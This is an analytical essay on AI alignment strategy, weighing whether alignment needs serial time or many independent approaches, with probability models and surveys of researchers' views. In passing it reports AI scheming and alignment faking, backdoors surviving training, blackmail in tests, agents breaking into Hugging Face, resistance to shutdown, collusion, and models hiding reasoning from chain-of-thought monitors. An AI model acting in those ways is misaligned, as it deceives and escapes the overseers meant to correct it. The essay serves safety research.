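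Computer security gives less support to the case for theory. In a comment on Bensinger's *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (2019), John Maxwell wrote that he couldn't think of any grand theory that had been useful there. Even in cryptography, he added, nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard. Security resembles alignment in that its engineers also defend against intelligent adversaries. But cryptographers have exact definitions of what a secure cipher must withstand, and those definitions let many people attack the same scheme at once. Alignment might likewise need good definitions much more than a finished theory, and definitions could take less time.

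### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, then working on alignment at OpenAI, gave a more hopeful account of the research in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published as *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). He named three large uncertainties. One was the conceptual problem of finding an approach to alignment that keeps working as AI systems become more capable. He thought the other two were "very amenable" to experiments.

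Some of those experiments concern human reasoning. In Christiano's approach, amplification, a person trains an AI system with the help of several copies of that system, so that the person and the copies together stay more competent than the system they are training. The approach relies on the hope that people could answer a very broad range of questions if they had enough time and help. Researchers can already test parts of that hope on volunteers, with many teams working at once. If two of the three uncertainties can be resolved by experiments like these, alignment research is not especially hard to parallelize.

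Soares could accept this description and still disagree about the time needed. In his model, people can divide nine-tenths of the work among themselves, but the remaining tenth determines when the work finishes. Christiano's reply therefore depends on how long the conceptual question takes to answer, and he doesn't treat that question as minor. He explained in *AMA* that he left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work.

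However, he has come to think the field needs less theory than he once thought necessary. In the 2019 interview he said he used to believe that an AI system must understand exactly what people want over the very long term. By then he thought the system only needed to respect people's short-term preferences well, so that they stay informed, remain in control and can correct its course later. If he is right, researchers can leave some of the hardest questions until after AGI, which would remove one or more long pieces from Soares's model. But Soares already wants only to aim an AGI safely at a chosen task, and he still expects that to take a long chain of theoretical work.

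Christiano told Wiblin that five years earlier his views had "bounced around" a great deal each year, that three years earlier they had done so less, and that over the past year they had hardly changed. One able researcher apparently took several years to settle on an approach, which suggests that conceptual work needs serial time, though in years rather than decades. This evidence is weak, since his views may also have settled because he stopped looking at alternatives.

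Christiano has also suggested that researchers usually either solve a clean problem about algorithms within ten years or prove that it has no solution. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepts this about clean problems but doubts that alignment is one. He thinks alignment may need more time because nobody has stated the problem formally without intuitive notions such as "trying to do something". Turning a vague question into a clean one, as Thornley did for part of the shutdown problem, may be the slowest step. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, many of Christiano's disagreements with MIRI are also messy, and nobody has yet made them precise.

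### Whether theory has to wait for the models

Soares's long pieces might also be impossible to start early. Another participant in the discussion of his note compared alignment theory with safety research on nuclear fusion, which is inseparable from research on making fusion work. Anyone who asks how to align an AI system soon has to ask how it will learn and what its design will be, and in 2022 nobody could answer that for AGI. Theorists who work without experiments will form mistaken ideas of what a very capable agent is like and have no way to find the mistakes. Amodei's comparison of early models to bacteria leads to a similar conclusion.

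Theorists can reply that very capable minds will have much in common however developers produce them, so a theory of such minds could apply to systems that don't yet exist. Thornley's theorem is general in this way, since it assumes nothing about how developers train the agent. But Thorstad's objection to the theorem could apply to any theory developed in advance, because such a theory may be correct and still fail to describe the systems that people build.

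If this objection is right, it weakens the case for starting early, but it doesn't shorten the long pieces of work. If a 25-year piece can begin only when highly capable models exist, the field needs 25 years after that date. The theorists, like the researchers who want to study frontier models, would then need their time late, but they would need more than any company's lead could provide. Soares expected "a handful of years if we're lucky" after the first rudimentary AGI. He argued that several developers would probably make the same discoveries at about the same time, and that poor security and open publication would spread them further. Trustworthy AI researchers that think much faster than people could perhaps shorten the 25 years.

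### What this implies for a single project

MIRI (2025) rejects even a single frontier AI project under tight international controls, with all other frontier AI development banned. In a post of 15 September 2025, MIRI wrote of this scenario, "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die."

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, make the argument in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that an international project would need a ban everywhere else to have the time it requires. They argue against making an exception to the ban for such a project, because an international team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than a single alchemist can. Pooling researchers doesn't supply knowledge that nobody has.

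An advocate of the single project can answer that its researchers would use the time to gain the knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that its managers would wait, because the project's scientists would keep proposing more powerful systems and promising medical advances and great wealth. The managers would have to refuse thousands of proposals, probably for decades, and might come to think that approving research was their job.

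Yudkowsky and Soares cite two disasters of 1986 to show how officials behave under such pressure. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a safety test after three earlier attempts, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after a series of delays. From these cases they suggest that people can bear about three postponements before they press ahead. This is a weak basis for a rule because they chose the cases for ending in disaster. A fair test would also count the launches and tests that officials postponed many times and then carried out safely or dropped. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are less confident about institutions than about AI.

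A full halt would not remove the pressure either, since governments would still have to refuse the benefits of stronger AI for decades. But a halt would leave no organisation whose purpose was to build it, and no staff with a system nearly ready to run. That difference seems real, though its size depends on how governments would run the project. A halt on building stronger systems need not stop people from studying existing ones, so theorists could still have something to test their ideas on.

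According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI has worked since 2023 to get the major governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until human knowledge has advanced. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should build such AI eventually. They propose investing in raising the intelligence of adults, which might produce people better able to do the conceptual work, though they say nobody has to accept that proposal to support a halt.

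Others ask for much less time. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* recommends a project with at least a short monopoly, partly because the ability to pause for even a few months at a time "could be hugely valuable". A forum comment, *My rough ranking of different ways superintelligence could be developed*, prefers an international coalition with a lead of ten years or more, which could invest heavily in alternatives to current methods of building AI. In Soares's model, a few months would help only a field that was already months from finishing. Ten years would be enough to finish pieces of work that take ten years each and can be done in parallel, but not any that take 25 years.

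People therefore mean two different things by "alignment needs serial time." Greenblatt and Larsen mean months, or perhaps a few years, of test cycles, which either consolidation or a joint slowdown could provide. Soares means that a few people need decades to find the right concepts. A single project would provide that time only if it built nothing dangerous for decades, which would in effect be a halt. Anyone who cites Soares in favour of a single project has to explain why its managers would hold back for so long. The need for more test cycles is not a reason for a 25-year halt.

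The theorists hardly need a frontier project. They can work in a university or a small institute with little computing power, whether one company or ten are training the strongest models. The number of projects affects them mainly by changing how soon dangerous systems arrive. Soares wants many more people to do this kind of theory, but he is too pessimistic about its chances to want everyone to rely on it.

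## The case that alignment needs many independent approaches

Many researchers think alignment mainly lacks independent ideas. They view every existing approach the way Soares views theory, as worth some people's effort but not something anyone should count on. Since nobody can tell in advance which approach will work, they want the field to try many at once. If one succeeds, everyone else can adopt it.

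The claim that nobody can tell which approaches will work is easy to support. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan asked Wentworth, an alignment researcher, what he wished the field knew. "I don't even know which things we don't know," Wentworth replied. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributed to the pace of technological change.

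### Kidd's case for more teams

Ryan Kidd's memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) gives five reasons for dividing alignment research among more teams. Kidd helps run MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and he wrote the memo as a list of claims for discussion.

He first argues that the existing teams may not have enough serial time, and that trying more things at once can partly make up for that. He also wants research agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", his term for independent approaches. He thinks a field without an agreed method needs more plans, especially for the worst case. New funders need knowledgeable people to lead projects and may otherwise back worse projects. He thinks alignment organisations should stay small, because one that outgrows its capacity to manage research loses its focus.

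Kidd thought the main obstacle was a shortage of research leads, the people who can choose a problem and direct a team. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, had shrunk partly because it couldn't hire or train enough research managers. MIRI had not hired for a long time, then took on five people as soon as one suitable lead joined. These are only anecdotes from 2023, but they show how a field with money and eager recruits can still start few new lines of research.

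Research leads are scarce partly because experiments give alignment researchers less guidance than most scientists get. A lead has to decide which danger the team is trying to prevent, and reconsider when developers invent a new kind of AI. Courses can train engineers in large numbers because the tutors only need to know machine learning. More engineers help a team pursue its existing approach faster, but having more leads lets the field pursue more approaches at once.

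Kidd's remedy is mentorship, which could undermine the independence he wants. Mentors pass on their assumptions along with their skills, so a hundred new leads trained by the same few mentors might found a hundred similar teams. He advises new researchers to learn how their mentors think without deferring to them, and he reports that MATS participants have usefully criticised several of their mentors' agendas. This is encouraging, though it is harder to start a different agenda than to criticise an existing one.

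### What correlation does to the odds

If n independent approaches each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With five approaches and a 10% chance for each, the chance that all five fail is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one success is about 41%.

Suppose instead that half the time all five approaches succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on people being able to judge a model's work. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 10% in those cases and 41% in the rest, or about 25% overall. If the five always succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single approach. The table gives the chance of at least one success for larger numbers of approaches, each still 10% likely to succeed.

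| Number of approaches | Never share one fate | Share one fate a quarter of the time | Share one fate half the time | Always share one fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 33% | 25% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | 45% | 33% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% | 49% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 78% | 55% | 10% |

Suppose each approach to alignment has a 10% chance of working, and that all the approaches succeed or fail together half the time and independently the rest of the time. With five approaches, cutting that half to a quarter raises the chance that at least one works about as much as adding three more approaches would. Without that cut, the chance can't exceed 55%, however many approaches are added.

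An approach that is unlikely to work can add more than a promising one if it fails for different reasons from the approaches the field already has. Suppose an existing approach has a 30% chance of working. A second 30% approach that works only when the first does adds nothing, while an independent approach with a 5% chance adds 3.5 percentage points. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) recommend often favouring techniques that fail in unusual ways over more reliable ones that fail together.

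Variety can still be the worse choice if extra work on one approach raises its chance of success enough. If two teams work on independent approaches that each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. If putting both teams on the same approach would raise its chance to 25%, the field should do that. So the case for breadth also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra work on one approach shrinks.

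The formula also holds only if people can recognise a success. Suppose each of five independent approaches has a 10% chance of working, and each one that doesn't work has a 20% chance of passing the tests anyway. If developers adopt one at random from those that pass, they get a working method 29% of the time and one that doesn't work 52% of the time. With a single approach, the figures would be 10% and 18%.

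Trying more approaches would nearly triple the chance of finding a method that works, but also the chance of finding one that only appears to work. The false method would matter mainly if it led developers to go ahead when they would otherwise have waited. People who favour variety therefore need good tests as much as Larsen and Greenblatt, who would spend much of a pause building them.

### Counting the conditions in one plan

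A similar argument applies to the plans of a single developer. The essay *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026) contrasts plans that set out one path to safe AI with plans that prepare for the failure of that path. Its example of a single path is the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, which the writer considers the best of the AI companies' plans. It works only if at least eight conditions hold:

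- AI abilities grow at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps.
- Once stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to work out protections.
- Google or somebody else can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
- Tests bring out dangerous abilities where they exist.
- The AI systems that help with alignment research are aligned, or people can easily spot that they aren't, or it doesn't matter.
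- Google spends enough computing power on alignment research when it could use it for something more profitable.
- An AI system able to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
- An AI system short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

The essay gives no probabilities. If each of the eight conditions had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 43%. At 80% each, it would be 17%.

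But meeting one condition probably makes others more likely, so multiplying their separate chances probably gives too pessimistic an estimate. Steady progress, for example, also makes it more likely that Google has time to work out protections. If all eight conditions held or failed together, the plan's chance would be 90%. The writer accepts in a footnote that the number of conditions is only a rough guide, and that what matters is the chance that they all hold.

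A breadth-first plan would include three actions that each depend on a different condition, so that a later one can still work if the earlier conditions fail. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of holding, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one holds, while a plan that needed all three would have a 12.5% chance of success. Google's plan already has some of this breadth, since it aims both to train models that don't pursue harmful goals and to limit the harm if that training fails. The fifth condition also has breadth, since any one of three possibilities would satisfy it.

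The writer wants companies to say publicly what they will do if a main step fails, and wants governments to require plans for several scenarios, such as fast and slow growth in AI abilities. The argument can also lead away from varied research. The writer's favourite example of breadth, a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, considers four scenarios for the future of AI. Barnett and Scher prefer the one in which governments build the means to halt AI development and then use them, which the writer says depends on the fewest conditions.

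One reader replied by asking what a breadth-first plan could consist of. The reader expects people to build a chain of AI systems in which each aligns the next, and thinks each step is more likely to succeed if people spend more time on it. If every plan for safe AI depends on such a chain, adding more plans doesn't remove the need for time.

Another reader suggested filling the training data with stories about AI systems that behave well. This takes few resources and doesn't interfere with other methods. It might also counter the fiction about hostile AI that Anthropic suspected had contributed to the blackmail. The reader doubted it would have a large effect alone, but thought several such measures together might.

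### Techniques that fail together

In engineering, "defence in depth" means using several protections at once, so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai calculate that ten independent safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail together only once in ten billion cases.

They then ask how far existing techniques might fail together. They consider seven conditions that could defeat a technique:

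- Developers refuse to pay the safety tax.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models start deceiving their trainers early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be no easier than doing it.
- Models behave dangerously in situations unlike their training.

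| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
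| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that stand for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | Christiano's approach, in which a person splits hard tasks among AI systems | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1 | 2 |

The top three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. All five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten the other two techniques, which have the same list of threats as each other. A company that uses all three therefore has much less protection than it would with three independent methods. There is some experimental evidence for this kind of joint failure. Dung and Mai cite a study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a "backdoor", a bad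 behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

The techniques with the fewest weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, are also the most expensive, so companies in a race have little reason to develop them. Dung and Mai think a publicly funded programme might be better placed to do so. Debate and representation engineering cost less and complement each other, but both could fail if models behave dangerously in unfamiliar situations, as could every other technique in the table except Scientist AI. Some techniques may also be hard to combine, since debate and amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, while companies usually add alignment later.

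Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if AI systems begin to resist shutdown, developers could switch to training them to have no preference about how long they run, as Thornley recommends.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the ratings are rough. For instance, they rate iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion in their table, but write in the discussion that it may be prone to both. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is. One shared weakness could be more dangerous than five if its condition is much more likely to occur.

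### How varied the field is now

The most complete survey of alignment research is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to November 2025. It divides the field into about 70 research agendas and links to about 800 papers and posts, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Part of that increase comes from a more thorough search. The accompanying *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20% a year.

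| Part of the field | Agendas listed | Examples of estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or monitoring a model's behaviour | 25 | Unlearning dangerous knowledge: 10–50 |
| Studying what happens inside a model | 14 | Reverse engineering: 100–200 |
| Tests and evaluations | 12 | Tests of ability: more than 100 |
| Theory | 9 | Natural abstractions: 1–10 |
| Many AI systems, or AI in society | 6 | Tools for aligning several systems: 10–15 |
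| Using AI to align AI | 5 | Weak-to-strong training: 2–20 |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 3 | Scientist AI: 1–10 |

Alignment research has many agendas, but most of the people work on a few of them. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on what they call iterative alignment, in which company teams repeatedly adjust existing models. Their estimates for eight of the nine theory agendas total 14 to 73 people.

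Iterative alignment also depends on many shared assumptions that the reviewers list, including that progress will be smooth, that dangerous abilities will be harder to achieve than alignment, and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. If one of these is wrong, much of the work of those 500 people could fail at once.

An agenda is not the same as an independent approach, because the reviewers group work by similar methods, similar aims or sometimes just a common circle of researchers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, another map of the field, covers roughly 115 organisations but has only 17 directions, some of which concern governance or strategy. Whether n is 70 or fewer than 17 depends on how finely the field is divided, so the number of agendas can't simply be used as n in the formula.

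Agendas also cluster around certain problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's page *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches agendas to core difficulties. Twenty-four address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six address the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist correction. These matches are the reviewers' best guesses.

A few organisations fund much of the work. Most of the industry funds iterative alignment. The reviewers name more than 20 agendas funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the review. A large funder can support unusual ideas, but if its staff misjudge a line of research, many projects may lose funding for the same reason.

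The research has also moved into companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how DeepMind and OpenAI once offered researchers more freedom and resources for alignment than universities could. Companies now develop most of the important components of leading language models. Safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at the five companies the Arb reviewers compare, and less than 1% at one. The reviewers also found no public alignment agenda for OpenAI, so outsiders can't easily judge how much its approach differs from its rivals'.

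The map relies on public information and only about two hours of work per entry. Its makers admit that it mostly captures work that has already led to papers, so it may miss the early, odd ideas that people who want variety care about most. A commenter from AE Studio, a company the map covers, pointed out that the company's entry listed three papers under invented titles.

### When researchers converge

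In the 2022 interview, Wentworth said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come from extremely different directions and were now working on basically the same problem. All three wanted to know what abstraction is and where human concepts come from.

Wentworth suspects that many kinds of mind will settle on similar concepts. Only a little information about any object reaches distant observers, and he thinks minds build their concepts from that information. People care about objects like water bottles rather than the particles in them, so he sees understanding our concepts of such objects as a step towards understanding human values. If he is right, researchers might find human concepts inside an AI system.

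In *Research Reflections*, Abram Demski writes that he saw research partnerships drift apart for most of his decade in AI safety. Without an agreed method, he explains, researchers follow their own sense of progress and eventually disagree about which direction is promising. But in the weeks after a conference on the theory of agents at Carnegie Mellon University in spring 2025, he felt that he and his usual colleagues had arrived at a shared space.

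Convergence could mean that researchers have found the real bottleneck. Wentworth thinks people see the main obstacles only after working on alignment for some time, and then tend towards similar views. In that case, the field should put more people on the shared problem, and a researcher who left it just to be different would be wasting effort.

When several researchers settle on the same problem, their agreement is stronger evidence that it is the bottleneck if they reached it independently. Suppose a researcher is ten times as likely to settle on a problem if it is the bottleneck as if it isn't. Three researchers who reached it independently would multiply the odds that it is the bottleneck by 1,000. If two of them had followed the third, the odds would go up only tenfold.

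Alignment theorists read each other's work and attend the same conferences, and Demski noticed the change in conversations with colleagues he already knew. Wentworth is also describing a group that includes himself, and his example would leave out people who had moved to other problems. The weight of their agreement is probably much closer to ten than to a thousand.

Similar pressures can also produce similar results. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes this point about the concepts minds learn. It gives the example of sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins, which came to look alike although their ancestors were very different. Such convergence can be real and useful but disappear when conditions change. Alignment researchers also face common pressures, such as the need to persuade the same funders, so their agreement might not last if a new kind of AI appears.

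Other researchers have also questioned whether this problem is the right one. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan wrote formal proofs of several results in Wentworth's theory, then criticised its progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Even if the problem is central, researchers who agree on that can still try independent ways of solving it.

### Variety among deployed AI systems

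Some people use similar language for a different proposal, using many different AI systems at once. Hector Zenil and his colleagues argue in King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) that nobody can guarantee perfect alignment of an AI system with general intelligence. They propose an ecosystem of AIs with different goals and values that compete, cooperate and correct one another.

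To test the idea, the team gave AI models different roles, such as putting human welfare or the environment first, and tried to push them towards extreme positions with provocative ethical questions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but this resistance also made them harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. Open-source models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views. These results give some evidence about how models change their opinions in conversation, but little about whether one AI system could stop another from doing serious damage.

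People who want a variety of research hope to find a method that works before anyone deploys a dangerous system, and a failed experiment usually wastes only money and effort. In Zenil's ecosystem, the systems are already in use when they fail. If five deployed systems each have an independent 10% chance of a dangerous failure, the chance that at least one fails is 41%. The same figure made five research approaches look attractive, but here it is a reason against variety unless the other systems can contain the one that fails, and they might collude with it instead.

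Variety in research approaches can also conflict with variety among deployed systems. If one approach succeeds and every developer copies it, the deployed systems will become more alike and will all share any fault the researchers missed.

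## How researchers' views of difficulty divide them on this question

Whether researchers think alignment is limited by time or by ideas usually depends on how hard they think it is. Those who expect ordinary training to produce trustworthy AI systems see little need for a pause or for many new lines of research. Those who think no existing method will work expect little from six more months of applying those methods. Extra months matter most to those who think alignment is hard but eventually achievable with current methods.

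In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, uses Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment might be. At the easy end, alignment is trivial, or like the steam engine, which engineers improved by trial and error long before anyone had a good theory of heat. Further along, it is as hard as the Apollo programme, and near the other end it is as hard as P versus NP, a problem in theoretical computer science that has been unsolved for more than fifty years.

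Difficulty alone doesn't determine whether a field lacks time or ideas. Apollo was very hard, but its engineers knew what a successful landing would look like and could test engines, spacesuits and computers separately, so several hundred thousand people could share the work. P versus NP remains open because nobody has had the right idea. For alignment, much depends on whether researchers can tell a success from a failure.

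### How difficulty changes the value of time

In a simple model of iteration, a company trains an AI system, tests it and starts again whenever the tests find a fault. Suppose the tests catch 99% of misaligned systems and never reject an aligned one. If 90% of attempts produce an aligned system, the company usually succeeds on the first attempt, and extra time adds almost nothing. If only 30% of attempts do, the company needs about three on average, and the system that passes has about a 98% chance of being aligned. At two months per attempt, that takes about half a year, so a lead of several months could give the company enough time to succeed.

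If only 1% of attempts succeed, the company needs about 50 attempts to get a system that passes its tests, which would take more than eight years. That system would have only a 50% chance of being aligned, because about as many misaligned systems as aligned ones would pass. If the tests caught only 90% of misaligned systems, one would pass after about nine attempts, but it would have only a 9% chance of being aligned.

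When only 1% of attempts succeed, a longer pause achieves little. A training method that raised the success rate to 30% would help far more, and so would a much better test, but both require new ideas. The model leaves out learning, however. Real teams find out why an attempt failed, so the next one should have a better chance, and people who want more time are counting on this.

### The view that current methods will be enough

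Some researchers now think alignment is fairly easy. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks models learn human values fairly well from the human text they first train on, and that developers can fail many times and still recover. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so it doesn't depend on the field getting more time or more ideas.

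If they are right, the number of projects matters little for alignment, and people can choose between one and several on other grounds, such as the concentration of power. But Garriga-Alonso's argument also depends on a claim about the industry. He thinks failures will remain survivable because no new model will give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. He points out that new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress has been smooth.

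This is easier to believe while several developers have similarly capable models. If a single project were years ahead and misjudged one of its models, other developers might not have a system strong enough to contain it. Alignment may therefore look easy partly because there is more than one developer, although Garriga-Alonso doesn't draw this conclusion, and a single project could choose to advance in small steps.

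Other researchers accept much of the good news but doubt that it will last. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods of using AI to supervise other AI had worked better than he expected, but that many things will stop working once models far exceed human ability. Jan Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode".

### Trial and error with varied tests

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* presents a plan for the middle of the scale. In bowling, bumpers keep a beginner's ball out of the gutter. Here they are the audits in Anthropic's cycle of testing and retraining, together with monitoring after release. The plan is for early AGI systems with about the ability of human experts, and it rests on three claims about alignment:

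- It is not clearly trivial, because ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned system.
- It is probably tractable, because existing methods can align early AGI well enough, at least under ideal conditions, without a deep breakthrough.
- Its theory is not tractable in the short term, because researchers are unlikely to understand misalignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed.

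The plan depends on a fourth claim, that some known technique would probably expose a dangerously misaligned early AGI before it did irreparable harm. Otherwise, a company wouldn't know when to stop retraining. The bumpers would be unnecessary if alignment were trivial, and the retraining would never end if it were intractable. If good theory were only a year or two away, it might be better to wait for it.

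The writer's evidence that alignment is tractable is that companies have widely deployed frontier models without finding that any depart deeply from their developers' intentions. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which came after the essay, weakens that evidence.

The plan requires a variety of tests as well as time. The writer wants about half a dozen largely independent ones, including examining a model's internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Each round of testing and retraining slightly favours systems that the tests can't catch. With excellent versions of all the tests, a company might run thousands of rounds without much harm, but with only two or three tests, a handful of rounds could produce a system that evades them. A company with too few kinds of test therefore can't make good use of a long pause.

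One company could build all these tests itself, but the plan also allows for several projects. The writer expects a fairly small number of rounds to be enough, but acknowledges that aligning a system of human-expert ability could be enormously slow and expensive. In that case, the plan works only if competitors and regulators let developers take as long as they need. The writer also expects the plan to start failing with systems that reason far better than people, because they might get past the tests in ways nobody had imagined.

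### The hard parts that may still be to come

Hubinger thinks current models are pretty well aligned, but considers this weak evidence about later ones. He argued in late 2025 that researchers had so far met only the easier versions of the problems. He believes alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo program, and doesn't rule out that it is nearly as hard as P versus NP.

One of these problems is supervising systems whose work is too complex for people to judge. Leike also warns about this. Hubinger thought researchers had not yet met this problem, because people could still understand what models did, even if long records took some effort to read.

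The other is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. Researchers have already seen models pretend to be aligned, but those models were easy to catch because they wrote out their bad reasoning and people could design situations that exposed them.

In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance that each of three causes of bad aims would be a catastrophic problem. He put pretraining at 5–10%, and has since lowered this to 1–5%. Models trained only to predict have not become agents with aims of their own, even at much larger scale.

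He estimated a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, would accidentally favour a misaligned persona, one of the characters a model can play. He too links the blackmail in Anthropic's tests to fiction about AI. As models become more capable, training may instead favour the model's idea of how a real superintelligence would behave. A misaligned character of that kind could be much better at hiding.

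His largest estimate, 20–25%, was for extensive reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which rewards a model for gaining money and influence. Hubinger expects that enough of this training would make a model a coherent agent with long-term goals, and that most such agents would scheme to preserve those goals. Training that rewards only results would then not correct the goals, because the agent would produce the results anyway. He still considers this the most worrying cause, and thought developers had not yet done enough of this training to encounter it.

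To study these problems early, Hubinger recommends using "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned, much as biologists use fruit flies. Larsen and Greenblatt, for example, would train models to act like schemers. If the lessons carry over to the final systems, an extra year early on could be much more useful than it seems to people who expect to learn mainly from those systems.

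Hubinger doesn't expect trial and error to continue indefinitely. He thinks developers will eventually need a training method they can trust to produce an aligned model even when they can't check the result, and will have to test that method beforehand on model organisms. He also hopes interpretability will still allow some checking. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly, but isn't clearly better at keeping misaligned thoughts out of its processing.

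Hubinger wants both time and new methods. He supports using AI systems to do much of the alignment research, but warns that those systems may not have enough time if developers are racing each other. He doesn't say in the essay how many projects there should be.

### When the tests become less reliable

In *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also doubts that researchers will develop the theory they need in time. He thinks the central difficulty is generalization, the way a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. Researchers don't have a satisfactory theory of it, and he thinks they probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that ways of checking alignment methods are now arguably more important than the methods themselves.

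Pachocki thinks the main ways of training alignment have known weaknesses. Rewarding a model for following written principles works well on average, but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, still kept to a rule against manipulating people. Other methods build on the good conduct a model has learned from text, but intensive training on difficult goals can teach the model to bend its well-meaning reasoning towards whatever achieves the goal.

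OpenAI relies mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes down while it works. The company tries not to train that reasoning directly, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and trainers often have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any down.

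In the simple model of iteration, less reliable tests catch a smaller share of misaligned systems. If 30% of attempts succeed and that share falls from 99% to 90%, the chance that a system which passes is misaligned rises from about 2% to 19%. Spending time on more rounds would not fix this, but spending it on better monitoring might. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

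Pachocki doesn't think a slowdown alone is the answer. In his experience, alignment has advanced closely with AI in general. Human feedback was important for training the first AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with models that reason in words. Soares objects to much of this research because it uses up time, but Pachocki's examples suggest that some alignment methods would not exist yet without it. Pachocki also sees a need for strong AI to defend against other AI. These arguments suit a company that sells frontier models, but he also writes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

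Pachocki wants voluntary slowdowns until there are mandatory safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also fears that a few people with a very large computer could gain extreme power. A single project might make a slowdown easier but would add to that danger, while common standards would slow several developers at once.

### The positions side by side

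Some people think alignment research mainly lacks effort or rules, which the cases for time and for variety don't emphasise. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation. He says their systems would have to become "millions of times safer" to match the risks that society accepts from nuclear reactors. So people who agree about how hard alignment is can still disagree about how much time it needs, because they demand different levels of safety.

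In the table, "inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from a person's other statements, and an empty cell means the person has not stated a view in the works discussed here.

| Person or group | Stated difficulty | What they think is scarce | Project structure they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garriga-Alonso | Current strategies will be enough | Nothing critical (inferred) | |
| Dalrymple | 5–8% chance of extinction, even without further progress on alignment | | |
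| Anthropic, bumpers essay | Tractable but not trivial | Good independent tests, and time if alignment proves slow (inferred) | Any that gives developers enough time (inferred) |
| Amodei | 25% chance that things go very badly | A year or two to work on alignment | Several companies that slow down together |
| Greenblatt | 7% to 75% chance of takeover, depending on effort | Political will and time | International cooperation on a slowdown |
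| Russell | Solvable, but current systems are far from safe enough | Regulation | Regulated companies (inferred) |
| Pachocki | Unsolved, with no theory of generalization likely soon | Reliable monitoring | Developers under common safety standards, with international coordination |
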